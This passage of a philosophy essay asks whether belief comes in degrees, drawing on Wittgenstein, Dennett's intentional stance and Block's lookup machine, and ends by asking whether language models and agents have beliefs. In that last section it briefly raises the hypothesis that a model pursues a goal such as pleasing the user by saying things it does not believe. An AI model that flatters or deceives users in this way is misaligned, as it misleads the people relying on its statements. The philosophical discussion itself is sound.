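Her account suggests that someone with a half-formed belief may fully believe one part of it and lack the rest. Aeon's *Learning for Wittgenstein is a whole life undertaking* describes an adult in a literacy class who has a good grasp of consonants but leaves out the vowels when he spells. He may fully know one part of how to spell and lack another, so he doesn't have to half know anything. Similarly, the child who was studying the Pilgrims could fully believe that some people called the Pilgrims landed in 1620 and have no belief about who they were. A child who knows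 only that "three" doesn't mean one would also have a complete, though small, piece of knowledge.

Gradual learning is a good model for belief when a person has yet to learn part of an answer. It fits Geraldine less well, because she has all the information she needs about her son and marijuana and her reactions still conflict. It also doesn't explain Walter, who only sometimes acts on the fact that the kettle is broken. Learning another part of an answer wouldn't help either of them.

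#### Learning to cook paella by cooking it

In *The Puzzle of Learning by Doing and the Gradability of Knowledge-How*, Piñeros Glasscock thinks that Pavese has answered Ryle's argument from the way we talk, but he has a different reason for thinking that know-how comes in degrees, which is that three plausible claims conflict.

1. While someone is learning how to do something, she doesn't yet know how to do it.
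2. Some learners intentionally do the very thing they are learning to do.
3. Nobody can do something intentionally without knowing how to do it.

A novice who has cooked paella once with a teacher now tries it alone. She often burns the rice, but today she follows the right steps and makes a good dish. She surely cooked it intentionally, since she turned on the stove to heat the pan and would have lowered the heat if the rice had started to burn. The third claim therefore implies that she knew how to cook it, while the first implies that she didn't. Piñeros Glasscock's solution is that she knew how to cook it to some degree, which was enough for her to do so intentionally even though she still had more to learn.

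Pavese could say that the novice knew part of an answer, or a fairly poor one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Knowledge How* adds that gradual learning is compatible with her view, because it takes practice to represent a task in the practical way she describes. Piñeros Glasscock objects that intellectualists have to treat learning facts about paella and becoming able to cook it as two processes, when the cook seems to go through only one. He isn't satisfied with treating know-how as mere ability either, and cites research suggesting that repetition makes people more fluent but doesn't by itself give them the mental representations that experts use.

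He also worries that Pavese's account makes partial knowledge too easy to have. Getting almost anywhere starts with going out of one's front door, but someone who knows only that doesn't partly know how to get to Bogotá. Partial belief needs a similar limit. A child who has learned only that "Earth" is the name of something very big has not partly come to believe that the Earth is round.

### The first word the pupil read

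In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined a teacher who trains pupils to read aloud. He used "reading" to mean turning print into the right sounds, whether or not the reader understands them. One untrained pupil sometimes makes a noise when he sees a written word, and once the noise happens to be roughly right. A bystander says that he is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil goes on to get more words right, and after a while the teacher says, "Now he can read!"

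Wittgenstein thought it makes no sense to ask which word a pupil read first unless we adopt a rule, for instance that it was the first word in the first series of fifty words he read correctly. The question would make sense if "reading" meant having a certain feeling, because the pupil could then report when he first had it. It would also make sense for a machine that turned marks into sounds, as a pianola turns a paper roll into music, because the machine might have started to read only after someone connected certain wires. The change in the pupil was a change in his behaviour, and it took place over many words.

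One could reply that training must have connected something in the pupil's brain too, and that a scientist who could see it happen could name the first word the pupil read. Wittgenstein answered that we feel sure of this without having looked. His answer is weaker now that researchers can observe some of the changes in the brain as people learn to read. But even if we know what changed, there may be no first word. In Munakata and her colleagues' simulation, experience gradually strengthened the network's activity for a hidden ball. Someone could have inspected the network after every trial without finding a trial when it began to represent the ball. A representationalist can still expect some learning to be more like wiring up the machine, but only evidence about the particular case can show whether it is.

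The example supports two claims. The first is that someone can plainly have a capacity now even though there was no first moment when he had it. This is convincing, but it doesn't show that the capacity comes in degrees. Under the fifty-word rule, reading would be all or nothing. The lack of a first moment shows only that our ordinary use of "read" doesn't fix where reading starts.

The second is that whether a single performance counts as exercising a skill depends on what else the person can do. The pupil might say "house" correctly in March, before any training, and again in June, when he can read, but he is reading only in June. The sound could be the same both times, and Wittgenstein thought that what passes through the pupil's mind as he says the word could be the same too.

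It would be bolder to claim that the word he said in March later becomes one that he read. The rule about fifty words does make a word's status depend on what comes after it. If the pupil had fallen ill after ten correct words, the first of them wouldn't have counted as read, though he would have said it in the same way. But this dependence comes from the rule. Wittgenstein didn't think that, without such a rule, the teacher should later say the pupil had been reading after all.

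#### Light over the whole

Wittgenstein applied a similar idea to belief in notes from the end of his life, published as *On Certainty*. In remark 141, he wrote that when we first begin to believe anything, we believe a whole system of propositions rather than just one. He added, "Light dawns gradually over the whole."

Suppose Mina is four when her grandfather dies. She tells people "Grandpa died" but also asks whether he is coming to her birthday party. Her words are a little like the pupil's first lucky word, because she can do little else that goes with them. By eight, she has learned that death is permanent, that dead people don't get hungry, and that everyone dies, and she plainly believes that her grandfather is dead. The same two words now express a belief that depends on this knowledge.

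Wittgenstein's remark suggests that no single belief has to come first, which would answer Davidson's puzzle about a child's first beliefs. However, it is only a metaphor, and it doesn't describe what Mina has at five. It also fits some kinds of learning less well, such as number words, where children learn exactly what "one" means months before they learn "three". Mark Speece and Sandor Brent's 1984 review of research on children's ideas about death found that most children come to understand the main features of death between the ages of five and seven. Mina might learn these features together or one at a time.

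### When performance changes in kind

A learner may also start doing the same thing differently. In 1980 the brothers Stuart and Hubert Dreyfus, an engineer and a philosopher, proposed that adults learn skills in five stages. In their later version, the stages are novice, advanced beginner, competence, proficiency and expertise.

A novice driver changes gear when the speedometer reaches a number her instructor gave her. An advanced beginner also listens to the engine, although she can't say exactly what she is listening for. A competent driver chooses a goal, such as leaving the motorway safely, and plans how to reach it. On a wet bend, a proficient driver senses that she is going too fast and then decides whether to brake, while an expert eases off the accelerator without having to decide.

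Two drivers who differ in skill might take a bend safely equally often, so counting successes wouldn't distinguish them. Counting correct answers also wouldn't distinguish two pupils who always say that the Earth is round, even if one is repeating a sentence from her textbook and the other expects a departing ship's hull to disappear before its mast.

The evidence for the five stages is weak. The psychologists Fernand Gobet and Philippe Chassy have objected that little research supports separate stages, and that expert chess players search through possible moves as well as relying on intuition. The Dreyfus brothers supported their view of expertise with an experiment in which the chess master Julio Kaplan added numbers read aloud to him while playing very fast games, and still did well against a slightly weaker master. This suggests that he didn't need much conscious calculation, but the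 experiment tested only him. In 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters made more serious mistakes in fast games than in slow ones, so even they benefit from time to think. The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former ballet dancer, argues that experts often think about what they are doing and perform better for it.

Still, what guides a learner plausibly changes as she improves. But the Dreyfus brothers' picture of an expert who no longer needs rules or reasons would be a poor model for belief. Someone who has come to believe firmly that the Earth is round can usually still say why.

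### Where beliefs resemble skills

People can show a skill or a belief in many ways. Someone who knows how to tie a clove hitch can also correct a badly tied one, teach a beginner, imagine tying it, and work out why a knot is loose. Ryle described a sailor boy who can tie complex knots and judge other people's, but probably couldn't explain in words how to tie them. If he can have the skill without being able to explain it, an infant may likewise believe her toy is under the cloth without being able to say so.

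People can make mistakes and still have a skill or a belief, though for slightly different reasons. A mistake can be an exercise of a skill, as when an actor gets one line wrong. A man who believes that his car is at the garage may walk out to his drive with the keys in his hand. His mistake comes from habit and doesn't show that he has the belief, but we still attribute it to him because he then stops, feels foolish and goes to catch the bus.

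In both cases, one performance is usually not enough to judge from. The reading teacher waited for more words, and someone who wants to know what Mina believes at six should listen to more than one remark.

### Where they differ

A skilled reader gets words right, but someone can fully believe something false. For example, a man might be certain that the Earth is flat, plan his voyages accordingly and argue with his friends about it. So we can't measure how far a child has come to believe something by counting her correct answers. The counterpart of success at a skill is how well her actions, feelings and conclusions fit the belief, whether or not it is true.

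Knowledge involves both truth and skill. Stanley and Williamson (2017) point out in *Skill* that a wine-taster knows that a wine is a Bordeaux through her skill at tasting. A trainee who makes the same judgment may be right only by luck, but she may still fully believe it. Her limited skill therefore affects whether she knows it more than whether she believes it.

A novice also usually intends to learn. The cook makes paella partly to get better at it, and she has some idea of what a good one is like. An infant doesn't set out to become a believer, and Mina didn't practise believing that her grandfather was dead. But children also learn to walk and to speak their first language without deciding to, so this difference matters less than it seems, and walking is a better comparison than cooking.

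A more serious problem is that a learner driver already has thousands of beliefs, such as that the left pedal is the clutch and that the instructor wants her to stop. Ryle accepted that nobody could learn the breaststroke from lessons without understanding them, and that all but the simplest knacks require some intellectual capacity. Learning to drive may therefore be a good model for how someone who already has beliefs acquires a difficult new one. But it can't explain how a creature acquires its first beliefs, because the learner driver relies on beliefs she already has.

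Wittgenstein's pupils seem to avoid this problem only because he left understanding out of what he meant by reading. They could be "creatures of some other kind", and they can learn to turn marks into sounds without understanding the text. Nobody can leave understanding out of belief in the same way, so someone who explains first beliefs by comparing them with simple skills still has to say when a trained response becomes taking something to be the case. Starzak and Newen's account of information with many uses addresses that question more directly than the comparison with skills does.

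### What follows about Mina at six

Mina's aunt can't say when Mina began to believe that her grandfather was dead, but that doesn't mean Mina doesn't believe it now. Similarly, a pupil may be able to read even though nobody can name the first word he read. The aunt also shouldn't conclude that Mina believed it at four just because she said so, or that she has stopped believing it just because she laid a place for him at dinner one night.

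The comparison with skills doesn't show that Mina, at six, half believes that her grandfather is dead. She may fully hold some beliefs about his death and lack others, believing that he won't come back but not that he can't feel cold. She may be a borderline case because the word "believe" is vague. Or her reactions may be divided, so that she says he can't come back but waits for him at the window on Sundays. Her aunt could begin to tell these possibilities apart by asking about each feature of death on several days and watching what Mina does when nobody has mentioned him.

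The comparison with skills also doesn't show that a partial state will develop into a fuller one. We expect Mina to understand death better as she grows up because most children do, but a chess player can stay at the same level for forty years.

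## The intentional stance and the simplest believers

Mina's aunt can often predict what Mina will do without knowing how Mina learned about death. If Mina thinks her grandfather is coming on Sunday and wants to see him, she will probably wait at the window. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) built a theory of belief on predictions like this one. On his view, anything really has beliefs if we can reliably predict much of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. His simplest example is a thermostat, which he imagined making more complicated step by step to see what changes as it becomes more like a person.

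### Three ways to predict

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its materials, the forces acting on it and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot she leaves on the burner. Someone who takes the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell from how an alarm clock is set when it will ring, without knowing whether it contains brass wheels or silicon chips. If somebody fills the clock with liquid helium, it will no longer work as designed, and its behavior can be predicted only from the physical stance.

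The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, and a prediction takes four steps.

1. Decide to treat the system as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same grounds.
4. Predict that it will pursue what it wants in the light of what it believes.

For the second step, Dennett proposed attributing to the system every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience. A woman at a party could easily learn the ratio of people in glasses to people in trousers, but she won't form a belief about it unless it interests her. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, because they forget things, and it attributes no false ones. False beliefs need a separate explanation, which usually starts from true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something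 false that Jones told him because he knows that Jones said it and that Jones is clever. The third step is to attribute basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and survival, and then desires for whatever the system believes will help satisfy them.

The strategy works on people almost all the time, and on most other mammals. It even works on clams, since a clam that thinks there is danger will keep its shell shut. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. Dennett saw no point in sorting such cases into real believers and things we merely find it useful to treat as believers. But he excluded the lectern he was speaking from. One could say that it stays put because it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there, but everyone already knew it would stay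 put and could choose the belief and desire to fit.

### Improving a thermostat

At most, an ordinary thermostat believes that something or other is too high or too low, and that a certain action will correct it. Crediting it with half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, seems too generous, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. With different attachments, the same mechanism could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. Dennett then imagined a series of improvements to the thermostat.

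- The thermostat gets more ways of finding out about the temperature. It has an eye that can pick out people huddling and shivering, and an ear, so that they can tell it how cold they are.
- It learns some geography. If it finds out that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold.
- It gets more to do. It chooses the fuel, buys it from the cheapest reliable dealer, and checks the weather stripping.

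Each of the thermostat's states now has more uses. The thermostat can conclude that the room is cold by looking, listening or reasoning, and can use that conclusion to decide whether to order fuel or inspect a window. Starzak and Newen measure how belief-like an animal's information is by the number of uses it has, and the thermostat's information would also rank higher on that measure.

The improvements also rule out other interpretations. Nobody could connect this device to a train and expect it to work, and if somebody moved it to another building, it would detect the change and adjust. Eventually only one interpretation of its states works in practice, though others always remain possible in principle. Dennett was then willing to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

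If we improve a thermostat step by step, there is no particular step at which it starts to have beliefs. Dennett wrote that there is "no magic moment" between a simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world around it. A thermostat's representation of the world is minimal, a household robot's is richer and a person's is much richer still. He thought these differences were all of degree, but so large that understanding a thermostat tells us very little about how a person's mind is organised.

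Even a person's surroundings don't completely determine what goes on in her head. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet exactly like ours except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. A woman who changed places with her double overnight would notice nothing, much as the simple thermostat works the same way whether it is controlling heat or speed. But Twin Earth has to match Earth in almost every detail for her not to notice, whereas the thermostat would work the same way after almost any change in what it is attached to.

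The lack of a decisive step doesn't show that belief comes in degrees. Wittgenstein's pupil similarly learned to read although no word was the first he read. The series also includes only improvements Dennett thought relevant. Davidson could object that none of them gives the thermostat the idea that it might be mistaken, and that without this idea it gets no closer to having beliefs.

### What makes a pattern real

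A way of talking can be useful without being true, so a good prediction may not seem enough to show that a belief exists. Dennett (1991) answered this worry in *Real Patterns* with six pictures, each made of ten rows of ninety black and white dots. The same program printed all six, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones in each row to make five black squares. It also added random errors, few in some pictures and many in others.

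Sending one of these pictures dot by dot takes 900 bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the picture has few errors, you can send a much shorter message that describes the squares and then lists the dots that don't fit. In the worst picture, the errors have wiped out the squares, and the list of exceptions is so long that this message is slightly longer than the dot-by-dot version.

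On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a full listing of them, whether or not anyone has thought of that description. The description can have exceptions, and we can list them, give only their rate (such as 25%), or ignore them. Engineers likewise accept some error when they use Newton's physics instead of Einstein's, because it is much easier to work with and nearly always accurate enough.

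#### A parcel sorter and a household robot

Two hypothetical devices show how this applies to belief. A parcel sorter sends 100 parcels down eight chutes. A household robot looks for its owner's glasses on 100 mornings, and each time we record which of eight rooms it enters first. Recording one of eight options takes three bits, so a full list of either device's choices takes 300 bits. We assume the recipient of the list already knows what was on each parcel's label and what clues the robot had each morning.

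The sorter reads the number on the label and opens the chute with that number. This rule predicts all 100 choices. Saying that the sorter believes each parcel belongs in the chute with the number on its label, and wants to put it there, predicts nothing more. This description is longer because it restates the rule as a belief and adds a desire. It may also mislead, since an agent that wanted parcels to arrive would look for another clue when a label was missing.

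The robot may have seen the glasses, heard them land on a table, been in the room when the owner said where she was going to read, or searched everywhere else the night before. If we say that it wants the glasses and believes they are wherever its evidence suggests, we predict its choice correctly on 90 mornings, whereas guessing would be right on about 12. Listing an exception takes seven bits for the morning and three for the room the robot entered, so ten exceptions take 100 bits. The other sizes in the table are invented for illustration.

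| Description | Parcel sorter | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| Full list of choices | 300 bits | 300 bits |
| Mechanical rule | 150 bits | 2,000 bits or more |
| Beliefs and desires | 200 bits | 150 bits + 100 bits for exceptions = 250 bits |

A mechanical rule for the robot would need a separate clause for each kind of clue and each way of combining them, so it would be longer than the list it was meant to replace. The belief-based description is shorter than the list, although it is wrong one time in ten. A complete account of the robot's circuits might predict all 100 mornings, but it would be far longer still.

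These figures leave out the information needed to explain the intentional stance itself. That is fair if sender and receiver already use the stance for people and dogs, but if they had to learn it just for this robot, the saving would disappear. Dennett made a related point about general systems of description. One could give a single picture a one-letter name, but a system that could name every possible picture of 900 dots would need names as long as the pictures.

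The test also has a gap, because 200 bits is less than 300, so talk of the sorter's beliefs strictly describes a real pattern too. We need another reason to say that this talk adds nothing. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* supplies one, called "the unity condition". An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many different sensations, and no single chemical explanation covers just those episodes. Saying that the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some brings them together. The robot meets this condition, since its owner's remark and the sound of glasses on a table have little in common physically. The sorter doesn't, because one mechanism already covers everything it does.

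### How many lapses the stance can absorb

When we take the intentional stance toward a system, we start by assuming that it is perfectly rational, which includes believing everything that follows from its beliefs and never contradicting itself. Dennett said that we then revise this assumption downward as circumstances require, but he set aside the question of how, which is the most important question for creatures with partial mastery.

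The robot example gives a rough answer. The description takes 150 bits plus 10 for each lapse, so it is shorter than the full list with up to 14 lapses in 100 mornings, but not with 15. This limit is not fixed, because it depends on the length of the record. Over 1,000 mornings, the full list takes 3,000 bits and each lapse adds 13 to the description, so the description is shorter with up to 219 lapses, or nearly 22%. A more efficient way of listing the lapses would raise both limits.

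The kind of lapse matters even more than the number. Suppose the robot goes wrong on 20 mornings, and each time its only clue was a sound. Listing these lapses separately brings the description to 350 bits, longer than the full list. But if the robot always starts in the bedroom on such mornings, we can add a clause saying so instead. If the clause takes 60 bits, the total is 210. If the 20 lapses follow no pattern, no such clause can shorten the description. The stance therefore works much better for a narrow range, like that of Petra, who can swim only in calm water, than for unreliability like Lucas's. We make this kind of exception for people all the time. If a deaf man doesn't answer the door, we say he didn't know anyone was there, and we still treat him as rational.

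A system can pass this test even though another stance predicts it better. The intentional stance predicts that a nine-month-old will search for a toy where she last saw someone hide it, but this prediction is often wrong if she has to wait too long. A psychologist who knows how many seconds she can wait will also predict her mistakes, using the design stance to consider how long her memory can compete with a habit. The design stance is better for predicting where she will search for hidden toys, but the intentional stance may still be the best way to predict whom she will crawl to when she wants comfort.

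Psychologists have found many lapses in adults' reasoning too. Stich (1985) defended their claim that people systematically depart from the standards of good reasoning, against philosophers who argued that no experiment could show this. If he was right, anyone who assumes perfect rationality will repeatedly make the same wrong predictions. A defender of the stance can add a correction for each known error, as with the robot and sounds. But with enough corrections, most of the predictions depend on them, and the corrections come from studying how the system works.

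Some lapses in rationality prevent the intentional stance from settling what a person believes. Dennett thought that when people seem to contradict or deceive themselves, there is no fact about exactly which beliefs they have. He compared such people to a partly melted amplifier, whose wiring nobody could draw with the usual symbols. He would presumably have said the same of Geraldine, who both suspects and denies that her son smokes marijuana. He added that when and why there is no such fact is still an objective matter.

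### Generosity to simple devices

Critics complain that Dennett's theory makes it too easy to count as a believer, since even a thermostat has a few beliefs under it. Dennett could reply that he requires attributions of belief to predict a great deal of a system's behavior. A thermostat's beliefs predict only when it will flip a switch, and anyone who examines its mechanism can predict that without them. But Dennett never said how much prediction is enough.

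A computer program from the 1960s shows that the theory attributes beliefs to fewer systems than it seems to. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block describes how Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist with about two hundred lines of code. The program looked for key words and ranked them. If a user typed "My father is afraid of everybody", it picked one of its stock replies about fathers, because "father" ranked above "everybody". Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private.

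She was taking the intentional stance, and for a few minutes it worked. But someone who knew the program's key words could predict its replies much better, including the silly ones it gave when users tried to catch it out. The program is therefore much closer to the parcel sorter than to the robot. Its success with users shows how readily people adopt the stance, not how well the stance predicts behavior.

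### A machine that looks up every answer

Block also imagined a machine that is much harder for the theory to deal with. Two people could type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour, because there is a limit to how much a person can type in that time. A large team of programmers picks out the conversations in which one party's replies are all sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and stores them in a machine.

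When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and prints the fourth sentence of one of them. It can keep this up for an hour whatever the judge types, but if it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. Block says that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", meaning that it has no thought or reason at all.

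Block aimed this example at the view that intelligence is a capacity to give sensible answers, but it is also a problem for Dennett's account of belief. Predicting the machine from its design would require the whole gigantic list, so it is far easier to predict it from what Aunt Bertha believes and wants. Because attributing her beliefs to the machine makes the description vastly shorter, the machine passes the test that Weizenbaum's program failed.

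The usual objection is that nobody could build Block's machine. On one rough estimate that Block considers, there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences, and an hour's conversation might contain a hundred sentences. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because his opponents are defining intelligence. This answer works against a definition, but it is weaker against the claim that any system we actually meet that can talk sensibly for an hour has something better than a list inside it. Dennett thought that behaving like a believer puts severe limits on a system's internal organisation, because a brain has to be compact and fast.

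The machine itself has the capacity to respond, which is all the definition requires. One could say that the beliefs belong to the programmers, as the beliefs we hear over a two-way radio belong to the person at the other end. Block partly agrees, since he thinks the machine passes on other people's intelligence. But the person on the radio hears each question before answering it, while the programmers may have died long before the judge asks his.

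Block's example doesn't imply that believers must be like us inside. He says it would be chauvinistic to deny intelligence to Martians just because they process information differently, and he rules out only one way of producing sensible behaviour. I think he is right that behaving predictably isn't, by definition, the same as having beliefs. But predictable behaviour can be very good evidence of belief, and it is most of the evidence we have for infants and animals.

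### Two interpretations that fit equally well

Suppose that Brown and Jones each attribute a set of beliefs and desires to Ella and use it to predict what she will do. Out of 100 predictions, they agree and are right 85 times, and they agree and are wrong five times. On the other ten they disagree, for example about whether she will order steak or lobster, and each is right five times, so both score 90. If neither can find anything in his failures that would improve his account, it is hard to say which account gives Ella's real beliefs.

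Davidson accepted that such ties are possible and compared them to measuring a temperature in Fahrenheit and in Celsius, which gives different numbers for the same facts. Dennett thought this comparison understated the problem, because people using different scales never expect different weather as a result, whereas Brown and Jones sometimes expect Ella to do different things. The same behaviour can contain two real patterns, and there need not be a deeper fact that settles which one is her mind.

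Dennett argued that looking inside Ella's brain might not show who is right, as someone who thinks beliefs are stored there would expect, because there might be nothing there that matches either account. He made a second set of pictures by starting with blurred clusters of dots and repeatedly letting a few neighbouring dots "vote" on their colour. The result looked much like the first set, with fairly sharp black squares, although no step specified squares. A person's orderly beliefs could similarly be the combined effect of many small processes. But this is only a possibility, and in *True Believers* he had expected some version of the theory that the brain uses an inner language to turn out true.

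Dennett thought the problem was negligible in practice for human beings. He borrowed the computer scientist John McCarthy's comparison with coded messages, where a longer message is less likely to have two unrelated solutions that both make sense of it. The problem should therefore be worst for systems that do very little. An interpretation about trains fits the plain thermostat as well as one about rooms does. An infant does much more than a thermostat but much less than her mother, so she should be somewhere in between.

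Even so, when two explanations fit the existing evidence equally well, there may still be a fact about which is correct. In the false-belief task, for instance, two explanations of a child's answers can fit equally well when there are two hiding places, but adding a third can distinguish them. To claim that there is no fact about what a child believes, one has to think that no such test would distinguish the explanations.

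### Useful to whom?

The remaining objection is that prediction reveals something about the predictor, who may call a system a believer only because they can't keep track of its parts. Robert Nozick imagined Martians so intelligent that they could predict everything we do from the movements of particles. We would be like thermostats to them, and they would not need to attribute beliefs to us. If having beliefs depended on whether an observer found it useful to attribute them, we would have beliefs relative to each other but not relative to the Martians.

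Dennett answered that the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares in General Motors, the Martians can predict exactly how his fingers will move on the telephone. But he could have placed the order with countless other movements, or in different words, and the effect on the market would have been the same. A Martian who doesn't see what these alternatives have in common has overlooked a fact about the world. How well the intentional stance would work doesn't depend on whether we choose to take it.

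The same thing happens in a simple artificial world. In John Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid is on or off, and one rule about its eight neighbours determines whether it will be on at the next tick. Anyone can apply the rule, so predictions made from the physical stance are never wrong. In principle, trillions of cells could be arranged so that together they play chess. An observer who realises this can predict the next move in seconds by asking what a good player would do, while an observer who doesn't has to calculate every cell. The chess is there to be found even though both observers know all the physics.

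This reply shows that the pattern doesn't depend on any observer's limitations, but too much of the pattern could still come from the interpretation. With a long enough dictionary, someone could match the ripples in a pond to the moves of a chess game, but the structure of the game would come from the dictionary. Millhouse (2021) proposes a stricter criterion, based on how difficult it is to interpret a physical system as having the pattern. If the system has the pattern to a high degree, a short computer program should be able to interpret it that way.

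An engineer could run such a test on the household robot by writing a short program that reads its memory each night and reports where the robot thinks the glasses are. If the reports match what the robot does the next morning, including on mornings when it goes to the wrong room, it is hard to maintain that the beliefs are only the owner's way of keeping track of it. If the engineer has to rewrite the program every night, the owner can still predict what the robot will do, but she has less reason to think it has beliefs of its own.

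## Philosophical positions on belief in language models

*Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024) defines a large language model simply as a computer program that generates continuations of a piece of text. Given "The cat sat on the", it assigns a probability to each word that could come next, such as "mat" or "aardvark". Developers first train the model on a vast amount of human writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. They then usually train it further to give answers that people rate highly. To make a chatbot, they put the model inside a program that repeatedly picks a likely word, adds it to the text and runs the model again, taking turns with a user. An agent also has tools, such as a web browser or a code editor, and its program records the work so far and keeps running the model until the job is finished.

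Suppose a museum asks an AI agent to find out why its website overcharges children. The agent reads the code, reports that the discount rule is at fault, changes the rule and runs a test, which fails. It then finds the fault in the code that calculates visitors' ages. We would naturally say that the agent believed the discount rule was wrong and then changed its mind. Philosophers disagree about whether this is literally true, largely because they differ on which capacities belief requires.

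### Checking words against the world

In *Talking about Large Language Models*, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan made an influential case for caution about attributing beliefs to these systems. In his example, Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a simple question-answering system built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Alice might say that both of them knew, which Shanahan accepts as shorthand, just as people say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed. But he thinks it would be misleading to insist that BOT really believes Burundi is south of Rwanda.

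Shanahan argues that a language model does not believe the facts it states, because it only estimates which words are likely to follow other words. It completes sentences about Neil Armstrong's walk on the Moon and Frodo's return to the Shire in the same way, and it matters only to readers that the first is a fact about the world and the second a fact about a novel. An encyclopedia also contains facts without believing them. For Shanahan, a system has beliefs about the world we share only if it can revise them appropriately when the evidence from that world changes.

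BOT can't do this, but a larger system might. Shanahan thought the word "belief" would be a little less misleading for a system that looked up its claims and corrected them, and he also considered systems with cameras and robot bodies. He remained cautious even about robots, because people learn language by living and acting among other speakers. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) later objected to being read as a reductionist. He accepted that a bare model encodes knowledge, but still found it misleading to speak of the beliefs of "a completely passive entity".

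Shanahan's argument is stronger about passivity than about prediction. He considered whether a model learning to predict text might develop internal mechanisms that deserve to be called beliefs, and answered that such mechanisms could not in themselves be sensitive to truth. That seems hasty. Most people who write about Burundi locate it correctly, so a mechanism that kept track of where countries are would predict their sentences well.

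Agents in use in 2026 go well beyond BOT. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* describes coding agents that divide a goal into smaller ones, write code across several files, run tests and try again when a plan fails. The result of the museum's test depends on what the website's code does, however plausible the agent's report about the discount rule sounded. So these agents meet Shanahan's condition fairly well for claims they can test, but less well for claims they can only look up, since those rely on somebody else's words. They still don't share a life with other speakers, which he also thought important.

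Goldstein and Levinstein give three reasons for caution about agents. An agent's goals come from a user's instructions, each session starts without any memory of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour reflects influences that may conflict, including its training, the developer's instructions and the user's. The first reason is weak, because an employee who does what her manager asks still has beliefs about her work. Memory seems to affect how long beliefs last more than whether an agent has them, and an agent that saves notes and reads them next time has some memory anyway. The third reason is more serious, because attributing a goal to an agent predicts little if nobody can tell which influence will prevail.

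### Meeting the demands of existing theories

Goldstein and Levinstein start with theories of belief, rather than with how models work, and ask what each theory requires. Nearly all require some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act.

"Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?", by Goldstein and Levinstein, collects five conditions for representation. An internal state should carry information about the world, help cause what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, have a structure that mirrors what it represents, and come from a process of selection, as an animal's senses come from evolution. The paper argues that language models meet all five. For example, researchers trained a small model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could then read the state of each square from its internal activity with an error rate of 1.7%.

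They accept that a system can meet these conditions to varying degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of them slightly. There may also be no fact about how closely a system's reasoning must resemble ours. So on their approach, a model could be a borderline case even if researchers knew everything about how it works.

Dispositions to act are harder to establish, because rewording a question slightly can change how a model behaves. Goldstein and Levinstein call this instability potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires, and suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent, so that an agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry another agent is writing. Or the model might have a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and pursue it by saying things it doesn't believe. The second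 reply needs independent evidence of what the model believes, because otherwise a defender could explain away any inconsistency as a lie.

Grace Helton argues that you have a belief only if you ought to change it when there is strong evidence against it, and that you ought to do something only if you can. A chatbot's weights stay the same while people use it, so it may seem unable to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein answer that a model does adapt to what it reads during a conversation. But if a user corrected the model about a train time, the correction would last only as long as the conversation. Helton's argument would then allow the model to have occurrent beliefs, which are active at the moment, but not dispositional ones, which would be stored in the weights. That would be a strange kind of believer, since a person isn't thinking about most of her beliefs at any given moment.

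Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply interpretationism to chatbots in *What does ChatGPT want?*. According to *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), Goldstein and Lederman look for something whose behaviour people can predict by attributing a coherent and fairly simple set of beliefs and desires to it. They think a chatbot in a single conversation qualifies. It tends to be helpful, honest and harmless, because its developers trained it to be, and it also pursues the goals the user gives it. One would therefore predict that the museum's agent will keep looking for the fault and will say so if it can't find it.

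Wilder holds in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that for a system to have beliefs, its behavior must be predictable from what it would believe and want, not just predictable. Alex Smolin and Wilder tested whether language models meet this condition. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), they report that it is useful to describe highly capable models in terms of beliefs and wants.

Interpretationism may also explain how a language model can make up a name for something new, which is puzzling if models only pass on text. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) defends the idea that even a model's new sentences can inherit their meaning from things people wrote. This is harder to defend for a made-up name, because no earlier writer used it for that thing. If the model has beliefs and intentions, it can give the name its reference itself.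 An interpretationist can say this without claiming that the model is conscious.

### Accepting the whole package

In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent—on par with humans" that knows, believes, desires and wonders about things. They name this view the Whole Hog Thesis.

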